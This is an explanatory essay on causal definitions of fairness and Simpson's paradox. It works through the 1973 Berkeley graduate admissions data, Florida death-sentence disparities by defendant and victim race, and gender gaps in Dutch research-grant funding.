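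One prominent definition allows only a policy of admitting all applicants with the same probability. Counterfactual fairness shows how this can happen. Suppose a college sees only race and test score, and the score an applicant would have had as a member of another group could be anywhere in the range. The chance of admission at each score in one group must then equal an average of the chances in the other group, and vice versa. The highest chance across both groups can be such an average only if all the chances are the same.

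A lottery of this kind can produce fewer graduates and a less diverse class than other admissions policies. For example, 100 applicants from each of two groups might compete for 100 places, with one group under-represented in higher education. Half of each group are well prepared and have a 90% chance of graduating, while the rest have a 50% chance. A lottery would admit about 50 students from each group, and about 70 of the 100 would graduate. The college could instead admit 55 students from the under-represented group, 50 of them well prepared, and 45 well-prepared students from the other group. About 88 of these students would graduate.

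The lottery result depends on how uncertain the counterfactual scores are. If belonging to a group shifted each member's score by a fixed amount, as in the red-car example, a college could subtract the shift and rank applicants by what remained. That would satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery, although the broader theorem could still apply.

Silva's paper separates predictions from decisions, though it does not respond to this theorem directly. In his view, counterfactual fairness limits what information a prediction may use, and an institution can then add other goals when it decides, such as a minimum intake from some group. Separating the two avoids the theorem only by giving up the requirement that the final decisions be counterfactually fair.

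Silva also considers how such a prediction could affect the people it is supposed to help. Prejudice from customers may make a business owner more likely to default, so even a perfect forecast of default would violate counterfactual fairness. But ignoring the risk could leave the owner in debt. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of failure so that the borrower does not bear all of it.

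These objections concern the use of causal definitions as decision rules, and they have less force against using the same definitions to measure discrimination. An auditor can find that an employer penalizes women by 10 points without proposing a hiring policy. The theorem also covers only preferences about who is admitted. People who object to unequal treatment regardless of who is admitted might still prefer a policy that is dominated under the theorem.

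## Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973

For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Eugene Hammel, an anthropologist and associate dean of the Graduate Division, noticed the gap. Peter Bickel, a Berkeley statistician, told Ritov (2011), in *A Random Walk with Drift*, that Hammel feared the government would judge the university biased and cut its funding. Because departments make the admissions decisions, Hammel had looked for the ones responsible, but he couldn't find them. Bickel replied that the overall gap and the departmental results didn't contradict each other, and gave him an example of what Bickel later learned was Simpson's paradox.

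According to Pearl and Mackenzie in *The Book of Why* (2018), the 1973 admissions never led to a lawsuit or federal investigation. Many retellings, including *The quantification of Simpsons paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (2021) and *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), nonetheless describe a lawsuit.

### The 1975 analysis

In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) deliberately began with the calculation they expected a naive investigator to make. They defined "bias" observationally, as an association between sex and admission decisions that is too strong to be chance. They defined "discrimination" causally, as a decision influenced by an applicant's sex when sex has no bearing on the applicant's qualifications.

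| | Applicants | Admitted | Expected at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8,442 | 3,738 (44.3%) | 3,461 |
| Women | 4,321 | 1,494 (34.6%) | 1,771 |

Berkeley admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if it had admitted men and women at the same rate, and chance would almost never produce so large a shortfall. To treat this as a sign of discrimination, Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women who apply to a given field are equally qualified. They also had to assume that the proportion of women among a field's applicants is unrelated to anything else that affects admission, such as how hard the field is to get into.

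They then tested each department separately. Of the 101 departments, 16 had no female applicants or rejected nobody, which left 85. Four of these admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. At the 5% level they used, about four of the 85 departments would show a significant difference by chance alone.

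The most extreme department on each side also has to be judged in light of how many departments were tested. In a single department picked at random, a gap as large as the worst one against women would occur by chance 69 times in 100,000. But the probability that at least one of 85 departments would have a gap that large is 1 − (1 − 0.00069)^85, or nearly 6%. For the department that most favoured women, the corresponding probability was 0.2%.

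The shortfall of 277 women disappeared because the assumption about fields was false. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants in English and 2% of those in mechanical engineering, and departments that attracted many women tended to be hard to get into. The correlation between a department's admission rate and the share of men among its applicants, weighted by size, was 0.56. Bickel and colleagues compared the process to fish of equal size swimming at a net with two sizes of mesh. The females swim at the small mesh and the males at the large one, so only males get through.

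For a campus-wide measure that allowed for this, they calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had applied its overall admission rate to them:

Expected women admitted = Σ (women who applied to the department) × (the department's admission rate)

The sum over departments was 1,433. Berkeley had admitted 1,493 women to these departments, a surplus of 60, which chance would produce about three times in 1,000. The same calculation for earlier years gave a surplus of 24 in 1969, a deficit of 4 in 1970, a surplus of 25 in 1971 and a surplus of 7 in 1972, all within the range of chance.

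In data pooled over the five years, two departments had admitted fewer women than expected, one by 16 women (29%) and the other by 40 (7%). Two others had together admitted 50 fewer men than expected. Bickel and colleagues thought one of the shortfalls of women probably resulted from a drive to recruit minority students, because most of the minority students admitted were men. Most of the departments that favoured women seemed to be trying to make up for long-standing shortages of women.

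They concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against female applicants. They thought the gap arose because earlier stages of education had steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields. On this reading, statistical parity wrongly flagged the admissions committees as biased. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of European discrimination law, notes that the apparent bias against women disappears under conditional statistical parity, which here compares applicants within departments.

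Bickel and colleagues also warned that their pooled measure could miss bias. They invented two departments, "machismatics", with 400 male and 200 female applicants, and "social warfare", with 150 men and 450 women. If machismatics admitted 250 men and 50 women, it would admit 50 fewer women than expected. If social warfare admitted 200 women and no men, it would admit 50 more women than expected. These differences would cancel, so the campus total would show no bias even though both departments admitted men and women at very different rates.

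### Six departments and three sets of weights

Most later discussions use only the six largest departments, which received about a third of the applications. The statistical software R includes their counts in a dataset called UCBAdmissions:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's rate minus men's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62.1%) | 89 of 108 (82.4%) | +20.3 |
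| B | 353 of 560 (63.0%) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) | +5.0 |
| C | 120 of 325 (36.9%) | 202 of 593 (34.1%) | −2.9 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33.1%) | 131 of 375 (34.9%) | +1.8 |
| E | 53 of 191 (27.7%) | 94 of 393 (23.9%) | −3.8 |
| F | 22 of 373 (5.9%) | 24 of 341 (7.0%) | +1.1 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) | −14.2 |

(Some copies on the web give department B 520 male applicants. The total of 2,691 requires 560.)

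About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Only 7% of the women did. This difference explains the overall gap, but it doesn't settle how sex affected admission within departments, because the six differences in the last column have to be averaged somehow, and the result depends on the weights:

| Each department weighted by | Men's rate | Women's rate | Difference in points |
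|---|---|---|---|
| Where women applied | 30.2% | 30.4% | +0.1 |
| Where all applicants applied | 38.7% | 43.0% | +4.3 |
| Where men applied | 44.5% | 51.6% | +7.1 |

The top row compares the 557 women whom the departments admitted with the 555 they would have admitted at the men's rates. For the women who applied, being a woman made almost no difference to their admission on average. The bottom row is the natural direct effect defined earlier, with men as the starting point. It describes what would have happened to the men if the departments had treated them as they treated women.

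The middle row follows *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page based on a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. The page presents the row's result as a sign that the process, if anything, worked against men. It also describes the choice of department as confounding the effect of sex, but department is a mediator here. Weighting by all applicants therefore removes no confounding and only compares men and women for one population among several.

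Department A causes most of the disagreement. It had by far the largest difference between the sexes, and it received 31% of the men's applications but 6% of the women's. Without it, the three differences would be −1.2, +0.1 and +1.2 points, so even the direction of the difference would depend on the weights.

It is also the only one of the six where chance does not readily explain the difference. That department is enough to reject the hypothesis that all six admitted men and women at equal rates, since chance would produce differences this large across the six about three times in 1,000. For all 85 departments, Bickel and colleagues put that probability at 29 in 1,000 with one method of combining the tests and 6 in 10,000 with another. When they tested only for bias against women, they found no evidence of it.

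These results complicate the usual summary that the bias vanishes within departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* describes the 1975 analysis as finding too little evidence to reject equal rates within departments. That is true of most individual departments and of the years before 1973, but not of the combined tests for 1973. By the paper's rule, unequal rates within a department show a direct effect of sex if no hidden factor affects both choice of department and admission. An auditor who assumes there is no such factor should conclude that some departments treated the sexes differently in 1973, mostly to women's advantage.

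### Kruskal's hidden factor

William Kruskal, a statistician at the University of Chicago, rejected the condition. He sent Bickel his objection after the article appeared, and it is included in a 1977 collection edited by William Fairley and Frederick Mosteller. In Pearl and Mackenzie's account, Kruskal pointed out that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both where people apply and whom the departments admit. He imagined two departments that admit every in-state man and every out-of-state woman and reject everyone else. With suitable numbers of applicants, these departments would produce the same data as the two fair departments in Bickel's example.

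In that example, machismatics admits half of its applicants of each sex and social warfare admits a third. Applying Kruskal's rule to the same departments gives this reconstruction, which may differ in detail from the figures in his letter:

| | Machismatics | Social warfare |
|---|---|---|
| In-state men, all admitted | 200 | 50 |
| Out-of-state men, all rejected | 200 | 100 |
| Out-of-state women, all admitted | 100 | 150 |
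| In-state women, all rejected | 100 | 300 |

An auditor who had data only on sex, department and decision would find equal admission rates for men and women in each department, even though changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. Data on residence would make it obvious that the departments admit men from within the state and women from outside it. Since 650 of the 1,200 applicants are from within the state, the departments would admit 54% of all applicants if they were all men and 46% if they were all women.

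(According to Pearl and Mackenzie, women came out ahead in Kruskal's figures when he compared applicants within departments. In the reconstruction they come out equal, because Bickel and colleagues gave the two departments equal rates.)

Residence and sex are already related in this reconstruction, since 45% of the men and 62% of the women come from within the state. A cleaner example shows how comparing people within departments can create such a relationship where there was none. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, that 60% of each sex are from within the state, and that the departments follow the same rule. (The numbers are again invented.)

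| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Easier department, in-state | 560 | 120 |
| Easier department, out-of-state | 240 | 280 |
| Harder department, in-state | 40 | 480 |
| Harder department, out-of-state | 160 | 120 |

The easier department admits 560 of 800 men and 280 of 400 women, which is 70% of each. The harder one admits 40 of 200 men and 120 of 600 women, or 20% of each. Overall, 60% of the men and 40% of the women get in.

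Department is a collider on the path sex → department ← residence → admission. Among all applicants, sex and residence are unrelated, but in the easier department 70% of the men and only 30% of the women are state residents. This difference exactly offsets the unequal treatment. This reverses the usual lesson of Berkeley, because the overall 20-point gap is the true effect of sex on admission, and conditional statistical parity, with department as the stated characteristic, does not detect it.

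The blogger mkffl (2022) constructed a similar example about promotions at an invented bank. The bank never promotes local minority employees or expatriate non-minority employees, yet the promotion rates in each business unit match those in a model with no discrimination.

Bickel replied that controlling for the unit that makes the decision is different from controlling for a criterion for the decision. He also asked what anyone means by bias, and Pearl and Mackenzie thought he sounded unsure of his distinction. The distinction helps identify who is responsible, because a department can only answer for the people who apply to it. But it doesn't resolve Kruskal's doubt about whether the men and women who apply to a department are comparable.

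Kruskal's rule is deliberately extreme, and a realistic hidden factor would conceal less. The earlier Berkeley records also count somewhat against a large concealed penalty. When Bickel and colleagues combined the department tests for 1969, 1970 and 1971, the departments differed from equal treatment no more than chance would predict. To produce that result, a hidden factor would have had to offset the penalty in one department after another. This is not strong evidence, because many departments had few female applicants, so a moderate penalty could have gone unnoticed. The three years are also not independent confirmations, since a stable penalty and a stable hidden factor would cancel in every year.

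Kruskal doubted that any purely observational study, as opposed to an experiment with, for example, fake application forms, could clear the university. Pearl and Mackenzie argue that randomly assigning applicants to departments in such an experiment would distort the decisions, because a history department would find it very odd to receive an application from someone with top marks in electromagnetism and poor marks in history. They prefer to let applicants choose their departments and to randomize only the sex stated on the form.

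### Unrecorded qualifications

The records contain no measure of the applicants' qualifications. Bickel and colleagues recognized that their comparison assumed men and women were equally qualified. They suggested that test scores and undergraduate grades could in principle be used to check this assumption, but saw enormous practical difficulties. They also admitted that the assumption was false in its broadest sense, because women had less preparation in mathematics, which many fields required.

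If only unusually able or determined women applied to departments dominated by men, equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination, as in the earlier example of two departments with the same admissions table. Department A is an obvious candidate, since only 12% of its applicants were women. Its 20-point difference in women's favour might mean that the department favoured women, that the women who applied were better qualified, or even that they were so much better qualified that they overcame a penalty against them.

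A sensitivity analysis can estimate how much application quality would have to differ between women and men for each explanation to hold. Suppose a strong application is 50 percentage points more likely to succeed than an ordinary one. Strong applications would then have to be about 41 points more common among women than among men to explain the whole difference in department A, but only 10 points more common to hide a 5-point penalty against women in a department with equal admission rates.

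Conversely, if women were less prepared on average, departments that admitted them at the same rate as men were favouring them. Grades and test scores would help to distinguish these possibilities, but not completely, because earlier discrimination may have affected the scores.

### Whether the choice of department was neutral

The 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates in the six largest departments would remain even if every department judged its applicants fairly. When departments are weighted by how many women applied to each, the whole gap is explained by men and women applying to departments with different admission rates. Whether the gap counts as discrimination depends on why they applied to different departments.

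Bickel and colleagues thought bias had influenced those choices. They wrote that "socialization and education" had pushed women toward fields with less funding, fewer completed degrees and poorer job prospects. Programmes that required more undergraduate mathematics tended to admit a larger share of their applicants (a correlation of 0.38 across 83 programmes), possibly because people who lacked the mathematics for their preferred field applied to less mathematical departments instead. Students in the humanities and social sciences also took longer to finish, which left fewer places for new students.

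*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that accounts of Simpson's paradox often omit this part. It argues that the causes of the differences in department choice can make the outcome unfair even if the admissions decisions were fair. Pearl and Mackenzie, by contrast, consider these causes outside Berkeley's control and so do not count them as discrimination *by the university*.

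The two positions are compatible if schools and families did all of the steering, but some of it could have come from Berkeley. An engineering department might have treated its female students badly, and prospective applicants might have heard about it. Its brochures or recruiters might have made women feel unwelcome. In either case, the path from sex through department to admission would include discrimination by the institution under audit, and a comparison within departments would exclude it by design.

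The admissions file can't show how much of this happened, because it records only the department each person chose. It also omits women who considered graduate study at Berkeley but did not apply. An auditor would need other evidence, such as surveys of undergraduates and information about the departments' recruitment practices and the treatment of women already enrolled.

Identifying who caused the gap has practical consequences. Bickel and colleagues feared that federal agencies, relying on the misleading overall figures, would feel justified in withholding research money, which would also have harmed female students, including those in the social sciences and the few in the physical sciences. If the cause was poor preparation in mathematics, better teaching for girls in schools would have addressed it, but new rules for admissions committees would not. If hostile departments were keeping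 women away, the university could have acted directly.

### Testing for a direct effect with a hidden cause

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* takes up Kruskal's objection with modern methods. According to the paper, earlier work on causal fairness had repeatedly used the Berkeley example without giving a definite answer for the case in which a hidden factor affects both the choice of department and admission. Let A be sex (0 for women, 1 for men), D the department, Ŷ the decision and U the hidden factor. The model is:

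D = f(A, U, noise)

Ŷ = g(A, D, U, noise)

The functions f and g can take any form, and U can stand for residence, technical skill or several factors at once. The admission decision cannot affect department or sex because it comes after both. The paper also assumes that U does not cause sex and, at first, that the records are unfiltered.

The question is whether the data could come from a version of this model in which g does not depend on A. Sex would then be an *instrumental variable*, which means that it affects the decision only through the department and shares no causes with the decision. Economists and medical researchers use such variables to study treatments when hidden factors affect who receives them. Pearl showed in 1995 that the assumption has a consequence that recorded frequencies can contradict. In this case, for every department d:

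P(Ŷ = 1, D = d | A = 0) + P(Ŷ = 0, D = d | A = 1) ≤ 1

The same must hold with the sexes exchanged. To see why, suppose that sex has no direct effect on admission, and imagine that everyone applied to department d. The share who would get in and the share who would be rejected add up to 100%. Both shares are the same for men and women, since nothing hidden is related to sex. The share of all women who actually applied to d and got in cannot exceed the first share, and the share of all men who actually applied to d and were rejected cannot exceed the second. These two actual shares therefore cannot add up to more than 100%.

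The paper proves a converse for two sexes, two decisions and any finite number of departments. If the frequencies satisfy all the inequalities, some model without a direct effect reproduces those frequencies exactly. The inequalities are equivalent to the earlier check on the controlled direct effect, because they hold exactly when zero lies within the bounds for every department.

The records are a finite sample, so the paper uses a Bayesian test to allow for chance. The six-department data have 24 combinations of sex, department and decision. The test starts with a flat *prior*, which treats every set of probabilities for these combinations as equally plausible, and updates it with the recorded counts. It then draws a million sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and checks each one against the inequalities. None violated them, so the probability that the inequalities hold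 is at least 99.9996%, up to a small error from the random drawing. Two other statistical tests also found no violation. The paper concludes that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

That near-certainty is about the inequalities, not about fairness. The women department C rejected were 21.3% of all female applicants to the six departments, and the men it admitted were 4.5% of all male applicants. These add up to 25.8%, the highest sum of any department. As noted earlier, a violation is possible only if a department's share of the women and its share of the men add up to more than 100%. Department C's shares add up to 44%, also the highest of the six. Given where people applied, no set of admission decisions, however discriminatory, could have violated the inequalities.

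The corresponding bounds on the controlled direct effect are almost as wide as possible. If everyone had applied to department C, being a woman instead of a man could have changed the admission rate by anything from −81 to +74 percentage points.

The paper also varied the prior, and the result did not change. The strongest prior had the weight of 2.4 million imaginary applicants spread evenly over the 24 combinations, compared with 4,526 real ones. Getting the same result with this prior is further evidence that the inequalities are easy to satisfy, whatever the departments did.

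The paper acknowledges that the records may be filtered, since R's dataset includes only the six largest departments. It argues that allowing for selection adds possible explanations and so cannot make an undecidable case decidable.

An auditor who assumes nothing about the hidden factor can fairly call the case "undecidable." This verdict corrects the claim that the 1973 records alone show that the university did not discriminate. But unlike a sensitivity analysis, it does not distinguish between a hidden factor of moderate strength and Kruskal's rule, under which sex and residence determine every decision.

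### Distinctions for Dutch doctoral students

The same paper applies its test to data that Thijs Bol published in 2023 on 5,239 doctoral students at a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. The university awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Unlike the gap at Berkeley, this one remains when men and women are compared within academic fields. If no hidden factor affects both a student's field and the award, the data therefore show a direct effect of sex.

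Allowing for a hidden factor changes the conclusion. Again, none of a million draws violated the inequalities, and the paper calls fairness undecidable. This test was unlikely to give a different result, because so few students receive the distinction. A violation would have required more than 93% of the women, or more than 96% of the men, to be in just one of the six fields.

At Berkeley, a hidden factor would conceal a penalty from the comparison within departments. In the Dutch data, it would instead have to explain a visible gap. For example, the men who chose a given field might have written better dissertations than the women who chose it. Bol's data also include the proportions of men and women on each dissertation committee and supervisory team, which the test did not use. If the gap were larger where committees had more men, differences in dissertation quality could explain it only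 if they were larger there too.

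## Death sentences in Florida and research grants in the Netherlands

At Berkeley, a large overall gap mostly disappeared within departments. Death sentences in Florida show the opposite pattern. White and Black defendants received them at nearly equal rates overall, but at different rates once cases are grouped by the victim's race. In Dutch research funding, Simpson's paradox accounts for only part of a gap between men and women, though critics attributed the gap to it.

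### Florida, 1976 and 1977

The sociologist Michael Radelet published the Florida data in 1981, in *Racial Characteristics and the Imposition of the Death Penalty*. He studied homicides in 20 counties and kept only those between strangers, because courts rarely impose the death penalty on people who kill friends or relatives. A teaching handout, the University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson's paradox*, gives the numbers of death sentences:

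| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| White victim | 19 of 151 (12.6%) | 11 of 63 (17.5%) |
| Black victim | 0 of 9 (0%) | 6 of 103 (5.8%) |
| All | 19 of 160 (11.9%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |

Black defendants were 1.6 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive a death sentence. With Black defendants as group 1, the rate and composition terms are:

Rate term: 0.380 × (17.5 − 12.6) + 0.620 × (5.8 − 0) = +5.5 points

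Composition term: 12.6 × (0.380 − 0.944) + 0 × (0.620 − 0.056) = −7.1 points

The overall rates are nearly equal because two disparities offset each other. Whether the victim was white or Black, courts sentenced Black defendants to death more often than white defendants. They also imposed the death penalty more often when the victim was white (30 of 214 cases, or 14.0%) than when the victim was Black (6 of 112, or 5.4%). The victim was white in 94% of white defendants' cases but only 38% of Black defendants' cases, so the lighter punishment for killing Black people lowered the overall rate for Black defendants.

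Testing for statistical parity by the defendant's race misses both disparities, but an auditor who used the *victim's* race as the protected attribute would find the second one without separating the cases.

The evidence for the first disparity is weak. If courts had sentenced just one of the nine white defendants with Black victims to death, their rate would have been 11%, almost twice the rate for Black defendants. If the six death sentences for killing Black people had fallen at random among the 112 defendants, all six would have gone to Black defendants about 60% of the time. The 4.9-point difference in cases with white victims could also be due to chance. Radelet concluded that the defendant's race had no statistically significant effect, according to *Choosing Those Who Will Die* (Radelet and Pierce, 1991). Another researcher, Pomer, later argued that this conclusion was too cautious.

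The evidence about victims is stronger. A difference as large as the one between 14.0% and 5.4% would occur by chance alone only about 2% of the time. In a later reanalysis that Radelet and Pierce cite, the odds of a death sentence were 3.76 times higher when the victim was white.

Some of this disparity arose before any trial. The Toronto handout describes the defendants as convicted first-degree murderers, but about a quarter of them were never indicted for first-degree murder. Prosecutors obtained first-degree indictments in 85% of the cases with white victims and 54% of those with Black victims. Among the defendants indicted for first-degree murder, about 16% were sentenced to death in cases with white victims and 10% in cases with Black victims. An auditor who had data only on these defendants would see a ratio of 1.6 between the two rates instead of 2.6, because the data would already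 exclude many of the cases with Black victims.

### Ten thousand Florida homicides

Radelet and Pierce repeated the analysis on a much larger scale. They matched police reports of homicides from 1976 to 1987 with records of death sentences, which gave them 10,142 cases with an identified suspect and 368 death sentences. Where the race of both suspect and victim is known, the results are:

| | White suspects | Black suspects |
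|---|---|---|
| White victim | 227 of 4,645 (4.9%) | 92 of 731 (12.6%) |
| Black victim | 9 of 264 (3.4%) | 36 of 4,428 (0.8%) |
| All | 236 of 4,909 (4.8%) | 128 of 5,159 (2.5%) |

The 1981 table is a textbook example of Simpson's paradox, but the larger table is not, because in it white suspects received death sentences more often than Black suspects when the victim was Black. The direction of the average difference therefore depends on the weights. Weighted by the victims of Black suspects, the rate term is −1.1 points, which suggests that courts favoured Black suspects. Weighted by the victims of white suspects, it is +7.1 points, which suggests that courts penalised Black suspects heavily. The first figure depends on nine death sentences among 264 white suspects, and Radelet and Pierce warn that one or two cases would visibly change that rate.

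Even the large gap in cases with white victims, 12.6% against 4.9%, owes much to a further variable. Death sentences are about ten times as common when the killing accompanied another felony, such as robbery or rape. In cases with white victims and a recorded classification, this was true of 63% of the killings by Black suspects and 17% of those by white suspects. Comparing like with like narrows the gap a good deal:

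| White victims only | White suspects | Black suspects |
|---|---|---|
| With another felony | 109 of 725 (15.0%) | 76 of 415 (18.3%) |
| Without another felony | 64 of 3,418 (1.9%) | 8 of 248 (3.2%) |

The overall gap in these cases is 8.5 points, but it would be 2.6 points if white suspects' cases had the same mix of felony and non-felony killings as Black suspects' cases.

The same adjustment does not explain the disparity by the victim's race. Among killings that accompanied another felony, courts imposed the death penalty in 16.2% of cases with white victims and 3.3% of those with Black victims. For other killings, the rates were 2.0% and 0.4%. Radelet and Pierce also fitted a regression that allowed for seven non-racial factors, including the number of victims and whether the suspect knew the victim. In that regression, the odds of a death sentence were 3.42 times higher when the victim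 was white.

The regression showed no significant effect of the suspect's race, but it does not rule one out. The estimate is compatible with odds for Black suspects from about 20% lower to 67% higher than for white suspects.

Controlling for felony circumstances can hide discrimination if race affects how officials classify a case. In *Race and Prosecutorial Discretion in Homicide Cases*, Radelet and Pierce (1985) compared police and court descriptions of 1,017 Florida homicides and found that they differed in about 17% of cases. Cases of Black defendants accused of killing white people were the most likely to be upgraded to felony killings in the court record and the least likely to be downgraded. An auditor who relied on the court's classification would count some of this upgrading as a legitimate reason for a death sentence. The 1991 study used police reports, which avoids the prosecutors'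 influence but not any bias among the police.

The 1991 study also excludes 4,207 homicides for which the police had identified no suspect. If the police solved a smaller share of the killings of Black people than of other killings, the disparity per homicide would be larger than the disparity per suspect.

Other studies agree more about the effect of the victim's race than about the effect of the defendant's. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 28 studies. *Capriciousness or Fairness?* (Keil and Vito, 2006) says the GAO reported that the victim's race influenced capital charges or death sentences in 82% of them. The GAO found the influence of the defendant's race less clear. Eleven of the studies used Florida data, but seven of those used essentially the same records, so those seven are not independent evidence.

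Phillips (2008), in *Racial Disparities in the Capital of Capital Punishment*, still counted Florida among the states without a reasonably well-controlled study. He studied 504 people indicted for capital murder in Houston, where the race of both defendant and victim mattered and Black defendants were more likely to be sentenced to death. In Florida, the disparity by victims' race also appeared in executions. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds Disparities in Race, Gender, and Geography in Florida Executions* summarizes work by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner, who found that 56% of the state's homicide victims were white, but 72% of executions were for killing white victims. That comparison doesn't control for differences in the crimes.

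### Dutch grants, 2010 to 2012

In 2015 the psychologists Romy van der Lee and Naomi Ellemers reported that women were less likely than men to win a Veni grant, an early-career award from the Dutch research council, NWO. Across 2,823 applications, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Published figures for the women's success rate differ. Albers (2015), in *Dutch research funding, gender bias, and Simpson's paradox*, gives 17.7% for men and 14.4% for women. Physics Today's *Controversial Dutch study shows women continue to face gender bias in academia* (2015) gives 14.9% for women. The counts by field show that 177 of 1,188 women succeeded, which is 14.9%. The reported p-value also fits 14.9%, whereas a rate of 14.4% would have given a p-value of about 0.018.

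Albers, a statistician, argued that the result came from Simpson's paradox, because women tended to apply in fields where fewer applicants succeed. The sociologists Beate Volker and Wouter Steenbeek made a similar objection. The data needed to check it appear in Robitaille (2023), in *Homework 05*, a worked statistics exercise. The fields below run from the highest share of women among applicants to the lowest:

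| Field | Men funded | Women funded | Women's rate minus men's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical sciences | 46 of 245 (18.8%) | 29 of 260 (11.2%) | −7.6 |
| Social sciences | 65 of 425 (15.3%) | 47 of 409 (11.5%) | −3.8 |
| Earth and life sciences | 38 of 156 (24.4%) | 18 of 126 (14.3%) | −10.1 |
| Interdisciplinary | 12 of 105 (11.4%) | 17 of 78 (21.8%) | +10.4 |
| Humanities | 33 of 230 (14.3%) | 32 of 166 (19.3%) | +4.9 |
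| Chemical sciences | 22 of 83 (26.5%) | 10 of 39 (25.6%) | −0.9 |
| Technical sciences | 30 of 189 (15.9%) | 13 of 62 (21.0%) | +5.1 |
| Physical sciences | 26 of 135 (19.3%) | 9 of 39 (23.1%) | +3.8 |
| Physics | 18 of 67 (26.9%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) | −4.6 |
| All | 290 of 1,635 (17.7%) | 177 of 1,188 (14.9%) | −2.8 |

Women did apply more often in fields with low success rates, but this explains only part of the 2.8-point gap between men's and women's overall success rates. If men had kept their success rate in each field but applied to the fields in the same proportions as women, their overall rate would have fallen by 0.5 points. If women had kept theirs but applied in the same proportions as men, their overall rate would have risen by 1.8 points.

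The remaining gap between men and women could be due to chance. In *Reply to Albers*, van der Lee and Ellemers accept that the overall effect of gender is no longer significant once they correct for field. They point instead to an interaction, meaning that the gap differs from field to field (p = 0.025), and to lower success rates for women in the fields where women apply most.

The interaction is evidence that the gap between men and women varies by field, but not that women are at a general disadvantage, because they did better than men in four of the nine fields. The most significant difference is in medical sciences, with a p-value of about 0.016. Across nine tests, the probability of at least one p-value that low by chance is 14%. The *Reply to Volker and Steenbeek* adds that gender has a significant main effect in the model with the interaction. But this effect doesn't establish whether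 women are at a disadvantage overall, because it may describe only the gap in a reference field or an average gap that depends on how the analyst coded the fields.

The social sciences received the most applications of any field, and a gap there could shrink or grow when subjects within the field are compared separately. Volker and Steenbeek made that comparison, which van der Lee and Ellemers could not do because their data had no subject codes. But Volker and Steenbeek used data from other years and grant schemes, so their results don't directly settle what happened in the original sample.

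### Scores and panel decisions

Van der Lee and Ellemers also had evidence beyond success rates. Women were less likely than men to advance at each stage of the review. They received lower ratings than men for "quality of researcher", but not for the quality of their proposals or the expected use of the results. The researchers also thought the instructions and evaluation forms contained language that favoured men.

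The ratings point to where a difference arose, but they don't establish that reviewers were biased. Reviewers may have undervalued women's records, or the records may have differed, perhaps because of earlier discrimination or time spent on childcare. An auditor would need an independent measure of the applicants' work, but publications and citations may also reflect bias.

Later research found unequal evaluations even when the final rates were equal. Bol, de Vaan and Van de Rijt (2022), in *Gender-equal funding rates conceal unequal evaluations*, studied confidential assessments from the Dutch scheme. External reviewers gave men higher scores, but the panels that made the decisions largely corrected for this. Women were overrepresented just above the funding line, where NWO had told panels to favour women when applicants tied. A test of success rates alone would not detect women's lower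 scores, the panels' correction, or the harm the lower scores did to any woman whom the panel did not move up.

### The follow-up to 2021

After the 2015 study, NWO introduced training on implicit bias and changed the wording of its instructions. *Gender differences in Dutch research funding over time* (Albers, van der Molen and Bol, 2024) examined 16,249 applications made from 2012 to 2021 to the Veni scheme and to Vidi and Vici, two schemes for more senior researchers.

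Over the whole period, 15.1% of women and 14.2% of men who applied for a Veni grant received one. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in six, so the scheme comes close to satisfying statistical parity. After adjusting for field and year, the difference is larger and statistically significant, with men's odds of success 14% lower than women's. In the earlier data, by contrast, women were at a disadvantage, and correcting for field reduced it.

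Combining the ten years also hides a reversal. In a model that lets the gender difference vary by year, men's odds of success were 31% higher than women's in 2012 and 46% lower in 2021. In health research, for example, the best-fitting model predicts success rates of 10.7% for women and 17.8% for men in 2012, and 14.7% and 11.7% in 2021. Albers and colleagues found no significant gender difference in the Vidi or Vici schemes, where the numbers were smaller.

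The shift is consistent with NWO's measures having worked, and Albers and colleagues suggest that panels may now be overcorrecting. But their model assumes a steady trend across all ten years, so it cannot distinguish a change that began after 2015 from one already under way. They also warn that their results do not show that men are disadvantaged, since the men and women who apply may differ.

That warning applies especially to the senior grants. Women submitted 46% of the Veni applications, 40% of the Vidi and 33% of the Vici. If the women who remain are stronger on average than the men, as Albers and colleagues think likely, equal success rates could hide a penalty against women. In 2021, three fields added another filter to the Veni data when they began to invite full proposals only from applicants who passed a first round. NWO doesn't publish the numbers of men and women in that round.

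### Whether to hold victim's race or field fixed

The victim's race and the applicant's field are both mediators, as department was at Berkeley, so comparing cases with victims of the same race, or applicants in the same field, is an attempt to isolate a direct effect.

Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and disparity as an unjustified causal effect that may be direct or indirect. Under these definitions, whether it is fair to control for a mediator depends on whether the auditor wants to measure bias or disparity, and on whether the path through the mediator is justified.

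In Florida, holding the victim's race fixed is reasonable if the question is whether courts treated Black defendants worse than white defendants in similar cases. But the victim's race is not a legitimate explanation for the sentence, because nothing justifies a lighter penalty for killing a Black person. The path through the victim's race lowers the death-sentence rate of Black defendants because courts undervalued Black victims. An auditor should therefore report one comparison by the defendant's race and another by the victim's.

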